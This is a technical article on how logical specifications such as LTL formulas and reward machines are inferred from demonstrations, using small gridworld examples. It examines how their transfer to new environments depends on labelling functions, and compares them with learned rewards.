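# Atomic propositions and the environment dependence of inferred logical specifications

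## What are atomic propositions and labelling functions, and how is a specification inferred?

A logical specification is a formula or automaton that sorts an agent's possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, such as "reach a charger and never touch lava". Engineers write specifications by hand to verify programs and to plan for robots. Researchers also try to infer them from demonstrations. Someone performs the task a few times, and an algorithm searches for the specification that best explains what they did. The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that the demonstrator appears to maximise. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step.

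Advocates of specifications argue that they carry over to new environments better than rewards do, and cite a simulated world where a learned reward leads an agent into lava after a small change to the map. A rule about lava and chargers contains nothing about wind, walls or motors. But applying the rule still requires a labelling of which places count as lava, and that labelling is part of the environment.

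### A world of six tiles

Take a robot in a world of six tiles:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | plain (start) | lava | charger |
| **Row B** | plain | water | drying |

The state is the tile the robot is on, so the set of states S has six members. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a robot that tries to walk off the edge stays where it is. The dynamics are the probabilities δ(s, a, s′) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Here every probability is 0 or 1. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger grid where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32, whatever action it chooses. In both grids the next state depends only on the present state and action, which is the Markov condition. States, actions, dynamics and a reward function together make a Markov decision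 process, the usual model in reinforcement learning.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Suppose the robot goes down, right, right, up and left. It visits A1, B1, B2, B3, A3 and then A2, so it gets wet, dries off, charges and steps into the lava.

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is on lava". The finite set of propositions that a specification may use is its vocabulary, AP. In this world AP = {lava, water, drying, charger}. The labelling function is a map

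L: S → 2^AP

where 2^AP stands for the set of all subsets of AP, sixteen of them here. L sends each state to the set of propositions true in it: L(A2) = {lava}, and L(A1) is the empty set, ∅. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) describes the function as the link between the low-level process in which an agent learns to act and the high-level symbols that describe its task.

Some events belong to a move rather than a place. If the robot at A1 tries to go up, it bumps into the edge and stays at A1, so no labelling of states can mark the bump. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) therefore labels whole transitions, with L: S × A × S → 2^AP, where A is the set of actions. Labelling by state is the special case in which the label depends only on the arrival state s′, though the starting tile then gets no label of its own.

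With the state version, the robot's walk becomes this label trace:

∅, ∅, {water}, {drying}, {charger}, {lava}

The six sets leave out the actions and don't distinguish between the two plain tiles. A robot crossing a warehouse could produce the same six sets in the same order, which is why there is hope that specifications will transfer. Transfer also depends on L being correct in the warehouse, where a real robot has only a labeller, which is a sensor, classifier or pretrained model that estimates L and sometimes gets it wrong.

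Fixing which states make each proposition true is called grounding. Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL*, use the word for tying symbols to objects or states, and treat a labelling function as the inverse map. This differs from the philosophical problem of the same name. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have meaning intrinsic to the system that manipulates them, when their meaning seems to come from human minds. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, separates that "hard" problem from the "easy" one of reproducing the function of meaning, and a robot that has to stay out of lava needs only the easy one solved.

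### Eventually, always, until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, with infinite runs in mind. Demonstrations end, so work on inference mostly uses the finite version that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analyse. Three operators do most of the work:

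- "Eventually p" holds if p is true at one or more positions in the label trace.
- "Always p" holds if p is true at every position.
- "p until q" holds if q is true at some position and p is true at every position before it.

"Eventually charger" is true of the robot's walk, but "always not lava" is false because the last step is onto lava. "Not lava until charger" is true because the robot reaches the charger before the lava, and "until" places no condition on what happens afterwards. The formula does require the robot to reach the charger, so a robot that stays at A1 forever violates it even though it never enters lava.

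A formula can change its meaning when runs are finite. "Always eventually charger" requires the robot to be on the charger infinitely often in an infinite run, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that in a finite run it requires only that the robot be on the charger at the last step.

Any formula of this finite logic has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label set at a time (*DeepDFA*, 2026). Three states are enough for "avoid lava until charged". The machine starts in *waiting*. From there, a label set that contains "charger" moves it to *charged*, one that contains "lava" but not "charger" moves it to *failed*, and any other set leaves it in *waiting*. It never leaves *charged* or *failed*. The machine accepts a trace if it finishes in *charged*.

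| Tile | Label set | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | ∅ | waiting |
| B1 | ∅ | waiting |
| B2 | {water} | waiting |
| B3 | {drying} | waiting |
| A3 | {charger} | charged |
| A2 | {lava} | charged |

The short route, A1, A2, A3, gives ∅, {lava}, {charger}. The machine fails at the second tile, and reaching the charger afterwards does not change that. A stricter automaton for "reach a charger and never touch lava" would also reject the long walk, at its final step. Not every automaton can be converted back into a formula of LTL on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi show that automata can express properties that this logic cannot, such as a trace having even length.

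An automaton of this kind accepts or rejects a whole trace. A reward machine, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues, also has states and transitions, but it gives rewards along the way. In the version they call simple, each transition has a fixed numerical reward. If the transition from *waiting* to *charged* gives 1 and all others give 0, a reinforcement learner can train on the three-state rule. Stepping onto A3 then gives 1 if the robot has not yet touched lava or charged, and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on history, but the machine's state records the relevant part of that history, so standard learning algorithms still apply when the tile and the machine's state are treated together as the learner's state.

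In the general version, each machine state outputs a reward function over S × A × S, so the rewards can depend on details of the environment that no proposition represents, unlike those of a simple reward machine. This matters for transfer because only the simple version gets all its information through L.

### Choosing the most probable specification

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as a set of trajectories of some fixed length. Given the labelling function L, a formula determines such a set, which contains every trajectory whose label trace satisfies the formula. If the environment changes, the same formula can determine a different set. A follow-up paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), remarks that the abstract task "avoid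 lava" maps to a different set of trajectories if the workspace or the dynamics change.

Inferring a specification starts from the states, actions and dynamics, M; a collection of demonstrations, X; and a set of candidate specifications, Φ. The solution is the candidate φ with the highest probability given M and X. Calculating that probability requires a model of how a demonstrator with a given task behaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues base theirs on the principle of maximum entropy. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies φ at a certain rate, and as little as possible beyond that.

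Write d for that rate, which they estimate as the share of the demonstrations that satisfy φ. Write r for the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy φ. (The paper's symbols are φ with a bar and φ with a tilde.) Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory is its probability under random actions, multiplied by d/r if it satisfies φ and by (1 − d)/(1 − r) if it does not. Multiplying over all the demonstrations and taking logarithms leaves, apart from a term that is the same for every candidate, the number of demonstrations times

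score(φ) = d · ln(d/r) + (1 − d) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − r))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads at rate d and the other at rate r. It is zero when the demonstrations satisfy φ as often as random behaviour would, and it grows as d and r move apart. Since it also grows when the demonstrator satisfies φ less often than chance, φ and "not φ" would always tie. The paper breaks the tie by giving probability zero to any candidate with d below r.

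Suppose the robot makes four moves from A1 in the six-tile world, and every demonstration takes the safe route (down, right, right, up). There are 4⁴ = 256 possible action sequences, few enough to count by hand. All the candidates below then have d = 1, so the score reduces to ln(1/r).

| Candidate | Sequences that satisfy it, of 256 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| anything at all | 256 | 0 |
| always not lava | 117 | 0.78 |
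| eventually charger | 41 | 1.83 |
| drying, and later charger | 3 | 4.45 |
| not lava until charger | 1 | 5.55 |

The demonstrations satisfy the specification in every row, and the last one scores highest because it would rarely be satisfied by chance. The method also tolerates some failures. If one of the five demonstrations crosses the lava to reach the charger, the score for "not lava until charger" drops to 3.94 but is still the highest. With two such failures, it drops to 2.66 and still leads. With three, it falls behind "eventually charger", which all five demonstrations still satisfy.

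The same arithmetic shows that the score favours strict rules. Among nested candidates that the same demonstrations satisfy, the smallest set always scores highest, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this fact to speed up their search. "Reach a charger and never touch lava" ties with the "until" formula at four moves, because the safe route uses all four, leaving none after the robot reaches the charger. At five moves, 11 of 1,024 sequences satisfy "until" and 10 satisfy the stricter rule. If no demonstration touches lava, that difference of one sequence gives the stricter rule the higher score, 4.63 to 4.53. At the extreme, the score would favour a "specification" consisting only of the demonstrations, so Φ has to be chosen to limit this bias.

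Both rates depend on the environment. Computing d requires labelling the demonstrations with L, and computing r requires both L and the dynamics. If the lava tile were plain, the same 41 sequences would satisfy both "eventually charger" and "not lava until charger", so no demonstration in that world could distinguish the two formulas. The calculation therefore uses the dynamics to select a formula, even though the formula itself doesn't contain them.

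In the paper's experiment, the robot already has the rule "reach yellow (a charger) and never touch red (lava)", and must learn from five demonstrations not to charge while wet. A small grammar over four colours generates 930 candidate rules. The search took about 95 seconds, computed r for 172 candidates, and returned the intended rule: whenever the robot is on yellow and has at some time been on blue (water), it has not been on blue since it last visited brown (drying). Calculating r exactly is hard in general, and the team did it by encoding the dynamics, the specification and the robot's colour sensor in one compact data structure. The sensor is the labelling function. The experimenters supplied both the sensor and the four colours, and the true rule was among the candidates. The result is good evidence that the score and the search work on a task of this size, but the experiment did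 not test whether a robot could find the colours for itself.

Later work changed both the model of the demonstrator and the set of candidate specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that the original model suits only deterministic dynamics, or agents that fix their actions in advance. In a windy grid, it would discount the chance of slipping and so fail to predict that an agent blown off course will correct itself. They replace it with maximum causal entropy, which lets each action depend only on what has happened so far. The method in the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searches over finite automata and favours small ones, which partly offsets the tendency to infer overly strict rules. It can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

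*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys another branch of the field, which uses no dynamics. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes the standard problem as finding the smallest formula that separates traces marked good from traces marked bad, up to a permitted share of errors. The bad traces play the role that random behaviour plays in the score above. The data in this branch are already label traces, so someone has applied a labelling function before learning begins. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) drops that assumption and treats both the reward machine and the labelling function as unknown.

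## Why are specifications said to transfer better than rewards, and is the comparison fair?

An engineer can often find a reward function that makes a robot behave well in one environment, but Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that the same function may fail in another. They compare the reward function to a program that should work on every input, with the environment as the input and the resulting policy (a rule for choosing actions) as the output.

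In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall, and it can choose between two actions. The "dirty" action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The "clean" action leads to the goal without a collision with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The dirty action never succeeds because it always enters a bad state, so the clean action is better for every p below 1.

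Suppose we try to get that choice from rewards. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and a discount factor of 0.8 multiplies rewards and penalties for each step of delay. The dirty action is then worth 0.8 − r. The clean one is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a penalty of r at every step forever adds up to 5r after discounting. The clean action is better when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

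| Slip probability p | Penalty r needed for the right choice |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.30 | no penalty works |

Littman and colleagues give the top and bottom rows, and the other two follow from the same inequality. At p = 0.30, the only values of r that work are below −0.48, which amounts to rewarding the agent for collisions. This happens because a discounted sum depends on how many steps the agent expects to spend in bad states, while the task depends on whether it enters any. The formula "not bad until goal" fails at the first bad state, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying it takes the clean action whatever p is.

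Littman and colleagues, however, propose geometric LTL (GLTL) rather than plain LTL for learning agents. Suppose the task is "always good", and one action always keeps the agent in the good state while another lets it out once in a million steps. Under plain LTL, the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, yet no fixed number of trials is enough to tell such actions apart in every case. GLTL avoids this by giving each temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at each step. If that chance is 0.1, an action that leaves the good state once in a thousand steps satisfies "always good" with a probability of about 0.99, so small estimation errors have small effects.

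One experiment tests a GLTL formula on grids of 25 cells. The task is to reach red without touching blue, then go to green. In one grid, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The optimal agent walks around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends once the agent reaches red. The colours of the cells are given as part of the problem.

Two things weaken the claim of environment independence. Littman and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to memory, because the formula records whether the agent has met a bad state. A reward machine also keeps such a record, and one that gives reward only for reaching the goal without a collision would favour the clean action for every p too. The example is good evidence against rewards without memory but little evidence about rewards in general.

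The other problem is that someone has to choose a number for the expiry rate. At a rate of 0.1 per step, a five-step shortcut with an even chance of disaster succeeds in time with probability 0.30. A safe route of eight steps succeeds with probability 0.43, so the agent takes it. On a larger map where the safe route needs twenty steps, that probability drops to 0.12 and the agent takes the shortcut.

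### The lava illustration

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show similar brittleness in a learned reward. They removed the water and drying tiles from their gridworld, leaving the task of reaching a yellow charger without touching red lava. They then learned a reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which rests on the same principle as their own method. The reward could depend on three binary features: red, yellow and "is wet". With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged.

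Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues next removed the charging tile in the top left corner and kept the reward and discount factor the same. A safe route to a remaining charger still existed, but the path with the highest discounted reward now went through lava. A different discount factor could fix this, but they object that having to find one for the new map defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

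The six-tile world shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot earns 1 at the charger, where the run ends, and loses 0.5 if it steps on lava. The safe route takes four moves and is worth 0.69⁴ = 0.227. The route across the lava takes two and is worth 0.69² − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.131, so the robot takes the safe one. If a third row of plain tiles is added below and a wall replaces the water, the safe route takes six moves and is worth only 0.108. That is less than 0.131, so the robot crosses the lava.

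On the original map, any lava penalty above 0.36 makes the safe route optimal. An optimal robot therefore takes the same route there whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.7, so we can't tell from its demonstrations which one it has. A penalty of 0.5 fails on the larger map, whereas 0.7 makes every safe route better than crossing the lava. A robot that maximises the probability of "reach a charger and never touch lava" takes the safe route on both maps without needing a penalty.

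### What the new map left unchanged

The illustration tests a change of layout with the grounding held fixed. A charger disappeared, and everything else kept its correct label. The reward and the formula depend on the same kind of colour features, and lava was red in both maps. If the lava in the new map had been grey, the reward would not have penalised it, and a robot could have crossed it while satisfying the formula.

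The comparison is also uneven because the reward was inferred from demonstrations, while the robot had the rule about lava and chargers from the start. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that this rule, combined with the inferred one about water, is robust to changes such as the missing charger because any trajectory that satisfies both avoids lava and reaches a charger. This follows from the meaning of the formula if the labels are correct. But it does not show that five demonstrations would have been enough to infer "never touch red", and a learned formula that was too weak could also have sent the robot into lava.

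A formula can also be as tied to one map as any reward. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses a relative of LTL whose basic statements are conditions on numerical signals. One example formula requires the agent to reach the cell at coordinates (0, 4) within nine steps, and another requires it to stay at least one cell away from anything red. Neither mentions dynamics, but the rule about red makes sense on any map if the agent has a working colour sensor, while the coordinate rule is useless once the goal moves.

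It helps to compare three ways of describing the lava task.

| Description of the task | What reads the environment | If the lava moves | If the lava turns grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over named features | A labeller for "red" and "yellow" | Labels stay correct, but the trade-off between lava and delay may change | Wrong until someone corrects the labeller |
| Reward over raw observations | The reward network itself | The same trade-off, and the network may misjudge unfamiliar scenes | Wrong until someone retrains the network |
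| Formula over propositions | A labeller for "red" and "yellow" | Labels stay correct, and the agent avoids lava if it can | Wrong until someone corrects the labeller |

A reward over named features and a formula over propositions have the same grounding problem, because each needs a map from states to features. A reward that adds up weights for "red" and "yellow" depends on L as much as the formula "not red until yellow" does. The formula's advantage is in the column about moving lava.

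A reward over raw observations, such as camera images, has no explicit labelling function. It still has to respond differently to lava and red carpet, so the grounding problem remains, but the network's weights mix perception with the value of each outcome. Such a reward can respond to things for which nobody thought to supply a proposition, but nobody can replace its perception and keep the task. With a formula or a reward over named features, an engineer can install a new lava detector and leave the rest unchanged.

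A vocabulary also limits which tasks can be stated. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) connects propositions to a basic model of how a robot interacts with its environment, and establishes conditions under which a grounding is sufficient to express a task. For example, a robot whose sensors cannot distinguish hot rock from cold rock cannot use a formula about hot rock.

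### Two kinds of ambiguity

Rewards have a further weakness, which the lava illustration does not involve. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment and to different behaviour in another. The best-known family comes from potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

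where γ is the discount factor. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel except at the ends, so the optimal policy stays the same. Demonstrations by an optimal agent therefore cannot reveal which Φ the learner has mixed in.

In a simple example, a robot can be on either a plain tile or a charger tile. Its "go" button moves it to the other tile, and its "wait" button leaves it where it is. The true reward is 1 for every step that starts on the charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The function Φ is 1 on the plain tile and 2 on the charger.

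| Tile | Button | Next tile | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | go | charger | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | wait | plain | 0 | −0.5 |
| Charger | wait | charger | 1 | 0 |
| Charger | go | plain | 1 | −0.5 |

Both rewards lead the robot to the charger and keep it there. But the shaped reward gives 0 for the button the demonstrator would press and −0.5 for the other. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that "wait" moves the robot and "go" does nothing. If the learner stored the shaped reward by tile and button, a robot on the charger presses "wait" and moves to the plain tile. There it keeps pressing "go", so it never charges again, even though it collects the highest possible shaped reward.

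The failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. If it had stored the same numbers by transition, with 0 for plain-to-charger and −0.5 for plain-to-plain, the robot would have reached the charger after the swap. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping on full transitions preserves preferences under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. The robot fails because the learner averages Φ(s′) over the old dynamics and stores the result as a reward for states and actions.

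Storing rewards by transition does not solve this problem, because demonstrations carry no information about transitions that the old dynamics never produced. Before the swap, "wait" never took the robot from plain to charger, so a learned reward could assign −100 to that event and still fit the demonstrations perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity remains under all three standard models of a demonstrator, and that none of the models can guarantee that a learned reward has the right optimal policies under different dynamics, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. On their measure of how differently two rewards rank policies, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can be as far apart in the new environment as the measure allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments. These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse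 and Abate note that a learner that favours simple rewards may do much better if the true reward is simple.

A formula over state labels can't make this kind of error, because the vocabulary {plain, charger} has no proposition for a button and so can't express "press go on the plain tile". If the designer adds propositions for the buttons, the problem returns: "always, if plain then go" fits every demonstration, but a robot that follows it gets stranded after the swap. Part of logic's apparent advantage therefore comes from a well-chosen vocabulary.

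Symbols are ambiguous in another way. Suppose every lava tile in the demonstrations, and no other tile, is red, hot and next to a wall. A proposition in the formula could stand for any of these properties, and every candidate formula would get the same score because the label traces would be identical. More demonstrations under other winds or wirings would not separate "red" from "hot", but an environment with red carpet or grey lava could. A reward over named features can suffer from both ambiguities, since its designer also has to decide what the features detect. (Symbols can also be swapped within a formula without any visible effect, as a later section discusses.)

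### When inferred rewards do transfer

Research on reward transfer has mostly tried to remove the shaping ambiguity. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) does this by restricting the reward to depend only on the current state. If the true reward also depends only on the current state, and the dynamics link the states closely enough, the learner recovers the true reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward works under all dynamics. The paper also states the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. That seems too strong for rewards on transitions, since the transition version of the two-tile reward above is a counterexample.

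In their tests, the state-only restriction made a large difference. A simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, blocking the old path. Only their method with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the state-only reward it learned to crawl and scored 130, while a policy copied from the intact ant scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the transfer was well short of complete. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines when this approach works and expresses the requirement on the dynamics as a condition on the rank of a matrix.

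A labelling function L: S → 2^AP discards actions, much as the state-only restriction does for rewards, so a formula over it automatically gets the same protection. The lava reward seems to have had this protection too, since it depended on tile colour and whether the robot was wet. It still failed because of the relative weights it gave to lava and delay.

Another approach is to watch the same expert, or experts with the same reward, in several environments. Each environment leaves its own family of shaping changes undetected. If the families for two environments have only constants in common, exact knowledge of both policies determines the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.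 In its example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other, and actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The sign-flipped reward then fits both experts almost perfectly, but in a third environment, where actions matter, an agent optimizing it leaves the state whose true reward is 1 whenever it can.

An angle that measures how far apart the two families are can replace the yes-or-no condition. A large angle guarantees transfer to any dynamics on the same states and actions. With only one expert, transfer can still be guaranteed to dynamics close to the original. In a windy gridworld, rewards learned from experts in a north wind and an east wind transferred better to a south wind as the training winds grew stronger. The guarantees have large constants, so they may be useful only when the learner's fit is very accurate. The experiments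 used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error in transferring rewards. It uses demonstrations from one environment to optimise for another with different dynamics or a different discount factor. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries errors in the estimate into the plan. The paper solves both problems together, which cancels the leading part of that error. The method still requires choosing one reward from the family that fits the demonstrations, by fixing its average in each state under a reference policy, and that choice cannot be checked against the demonstrations.

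In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which of the available environments the expert performs in next. On a set of 100 random mazes, a version of their method reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert wanders at random and so reveals that all the ordinary tiles are equally good. For environments outside the available set, their bound includes an error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it concerns parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

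In their tests on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, a reward learned under a single set of dynamics did slightly worse in the worst case than copying the expert's actions. After training on a uniformly diverse set, the losses were 18.2 and 15.1. Learning from actively chosen dynamics cut the loss to 2.9. Rewards can therefore transfer well when they are learned from several environments, even though a reward learned from one may not.

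All of this work concerns changes in dynamics. Hao and colleagues assume that both environments have the same states, actions and reward. Villin and colleagues assume a known map from states and actions to features, and in their mazes the walls move while the goals stay on the same numbered tiles. The grounding is fixed here, as in the lava illustration. The methods for transferring rewards can need many environments to achieve what a formula seems to achieve with five demonstrations in one map, but the formula learner was given four well-chosen colours and 930 candidate rules. A fair trial would give both learners the same features, memory and demonstrations, then change the layout and the labels separately.

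### Composition without exchange rates

Formulas would probably keep some advantage in such a trial, most clearly in composition. Suppose one team learns a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and another learns a reward of −c for touching lava. If the only task is to avoid lava, every positive c makes the same behaviour optimal, so optimal demonstrations of that task do not determine c. But c matters when someone adds the two rewards. On the original six-tile map with a discount factor of 0.69, the robot crosses the lava if c = 0.1 and avoids it if c = 1.

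Two specifications combine without any such choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a specification as a reward of 1 for an acceptable trajectory and 0 for any other. The reward for the conjunction of two specifications is then the smaller of their two rewards, which is 1 only if the trajectory satisfies both. They joined the water and lava rules this way. They acknowledge that principled ways to combine rewards also exist, but those handle only "do both" or "do either", and an agent that optimises the combination may still break a safety rule in one of the parts.

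In *Comp-LTL* (2024), an agent first learns a set of simple policies, then combines them with Boolean operations to satisfy LTL formulas it has not met before, without retraining. This is transfer to new tasks in a known environment, since the method needs a model of the environment to plan. Still, it is hard to see how separately learned rewards on different scales could be combined in the same way.

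Because these specifications have no scale, they can't rank failures. If every route to the charger crosses lava, "reach a charger and never touch lava" gives 0 to all of them, so a robot with only this formula has no reason to cross one lava tile rather than ten. A reward with a penalty per tile would give it one. Specifications of this kind also can't directly express goals such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that such a goal can often be recast as a yes-or-no task. For example, in a race with some chance of losing at every step, an agent whose task is to win will run as fast as it can. That works when the environment happens to make slower runs more likely to fail.

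Composition also depends on the labels. If one team uses "lava" for red tiles and another uses it for hot tiles, the conjunction of their formulas is still well formed, but "lava" refers to different tiles in each half.

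## Which parts of a specification survive a change of environment?

A formula picks out a set of acceptable trajectories only in combination with a labelling function. For an environment E with labelling function L_E, the set is

T_E(φ) = {τ : L_E(τ) satisfies φ}

where τ is any sequence of E's states and actions and L_E(τ) is its label trace.

The dynamics δ do not appear in this definition, so changing them alone leaves T_E(φ) unchanged. For example, if a wind starts to blow but the states, actions and labelling function stay the same, every trajectory keeps its label trace. Since that trace alone determines whether the trajectory satisfies φ, the same trajectories are acceptable as before.

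The wind changes how likely each trajectory is. Suppose it pushes the robot up with probability 1/10 in the six-tile world, whatever action the robot chooses. The robot has to cross column 2, where the upper tile is lava, and the wind may blow it there from the lower tile. The best achievable probability of "not lava until charger" therefore falls from 1 to 0.9. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's remark that "avoid lava" maps to a different set under new dynamics makes sense if the set contains only trajectories that can happen. New dynamics can add trajectories to that smaller set or remove them, but they can't make an acceptable trajectory unacceptable.

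Whether a specification depends on the environment is partly a question of what the specification includes. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) separates an environment without rewards, a reward machine and a labelling function L. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* describes attaching L either to the environment, which gives a "labelled MDP", or to the reward machine, which gives a "labelled reward machine". A labelled reward machine is tied to one set of states, so only the unlabelled machine could move to a new environment such as a warehouse.

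### A new set of states

The old L has no value for the states of a new environment. The warehouse needs its own function L′, and one way to get it is through a map h that sends each new state to an old one. Call h meaning-preserving if every proposition in the vocabulary is true at a new state s′ exactly when it is true at h(s′). Then

L′(s′) = L(h(s′)), or L′ = L∘h for short,

is the correct labelling. For example, h could send every position at a charging dock to A3, the old charger tile, and every position under the furnace to A2, the old lava tile. A warehouse trajectory then has the same label trace as its image in the six-tile world, so φ accepts both or neither. The image may be impossible in the old world, where no robot can jump from A3 to B1, but this doesn't matter because the argument never uses the dynamics.

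Checking that h preserves meaning is as hard as the original problem, because the checker must already know which new states count as lava. The formula φ can't show which labelling is correct, since it is well formed under all of them, and with four propositions, even six new tiles have 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible labelling functions. The map h also can't produce a label set that no old tile has. If the warehouse has a flooded charger, its correct label is {water, charger}, which no old tile has, so someone has to label it directly.

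In simulation, L′ is often a few lines of code. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses pretrained models to build reward machines, lists separate labelling functions for each of its simulated environments. Two of its gridworlds, DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup, have identical code for "has key" but different code for doors, because one checks for an open door and the other for an unlocked one. All these functions read the simulator's internal records, such as the type of object the agent is carrying. A physical robot has no such records and would have to work out this information from its sensors.

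### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Formula | Correct labelling L | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A wind starts to blow | Same | Same | Same, though its error rate may change |
| Layout | Lava and charger swap places | Same | New if states are positions | Still works if it reads colours |
| Appearance | Red lamps replace white ones | Same | Same | Wrong |
| Objects outside the vocabulary | An open lift shaft | Incomplete | Same for the old propositions | Has no label for the shaft |
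| Ontology | A four-cell corridor turns out to have five cells | Its symbols may be undefined | Needs a map from new states to old | Needs rebuilding |

The effect of a new layout depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the robot's position, swapping the lava and the charger makes the old L wrong about both tiles, and a robot that relies on it will walk into the lava when it tries to charge. If the state includes the colour under the robot, one L covers both layouts. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) illustrates the problem using an agent that learns the positions and headings from which it can interact with a door, which are useless in a room where the door is somewhere else.

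James and colleagues address this by learning symbols from the agent's own view of its surroundings. In a building with corridors, the agent finds three symbols that it can reuse elsewhere: a dead end, a junction with a window and a junction with only walls. These symbols don't distinguish between places that look alike. None of the agent's skills is random, but because the dead ends look the same, its "inward" skill seems to lead from a dead end to a window junction half the time and a wall junction the other half. They therefore add a number to each symbol, such as dead-end(5), and prove that symbols and numbers together are sufficient for planning when the goal is a particular place. Reusing the symbols takes less work than relearning them, but the agent has to learn the numbers again in every building by trying out its skills there.

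A change of appearance makes the labeller inaccurate without changing L. A plain tile under red lamps is still plain, so its correct label is still ∅. But a labeller that detects lava by its redness outputs {lava} at the first tile, and the automaton for "avoid lava until charged" enters *failed* before the robot has moved. The robot's record of its progress is then wrong, even though the formula and the world it describes haven't changed.

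Correct labels don't protect against an object that the vocabulary doesn't cover. A robot that rolls into an open lift shaft produces the label ∅ on the way in, and "always not lava" is true of its whole trajectory. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the task ends, a condition that fails here. Ruling out this trajectory requires adding both the proposition "shaft" to the vocabulary and "always not shaft" to the specification, since a formula that doesn't mention the new proposition accepts the same trajectories as before.

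A vocabulary can also be too fine. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that has learned to make coffee in a mug and now has to use a glass. A reward machine with a single symbol for "cup" covers both, but it can't express a task in which only the mug will do. Expressing that task takes separate symbols for "mug" and "glass", which make the machine larger. The right choice depends on tasks that the designer hasn't seen yet.

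### When the old symbols have no counterpart

In this literature, an agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for the situation where an agent's goal refers to things that its new model doesn't contain. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might have to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces that model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. A proposition such as "the region is at 20 degrees" then doesn't correspond to any states in the new model until someone translates it.

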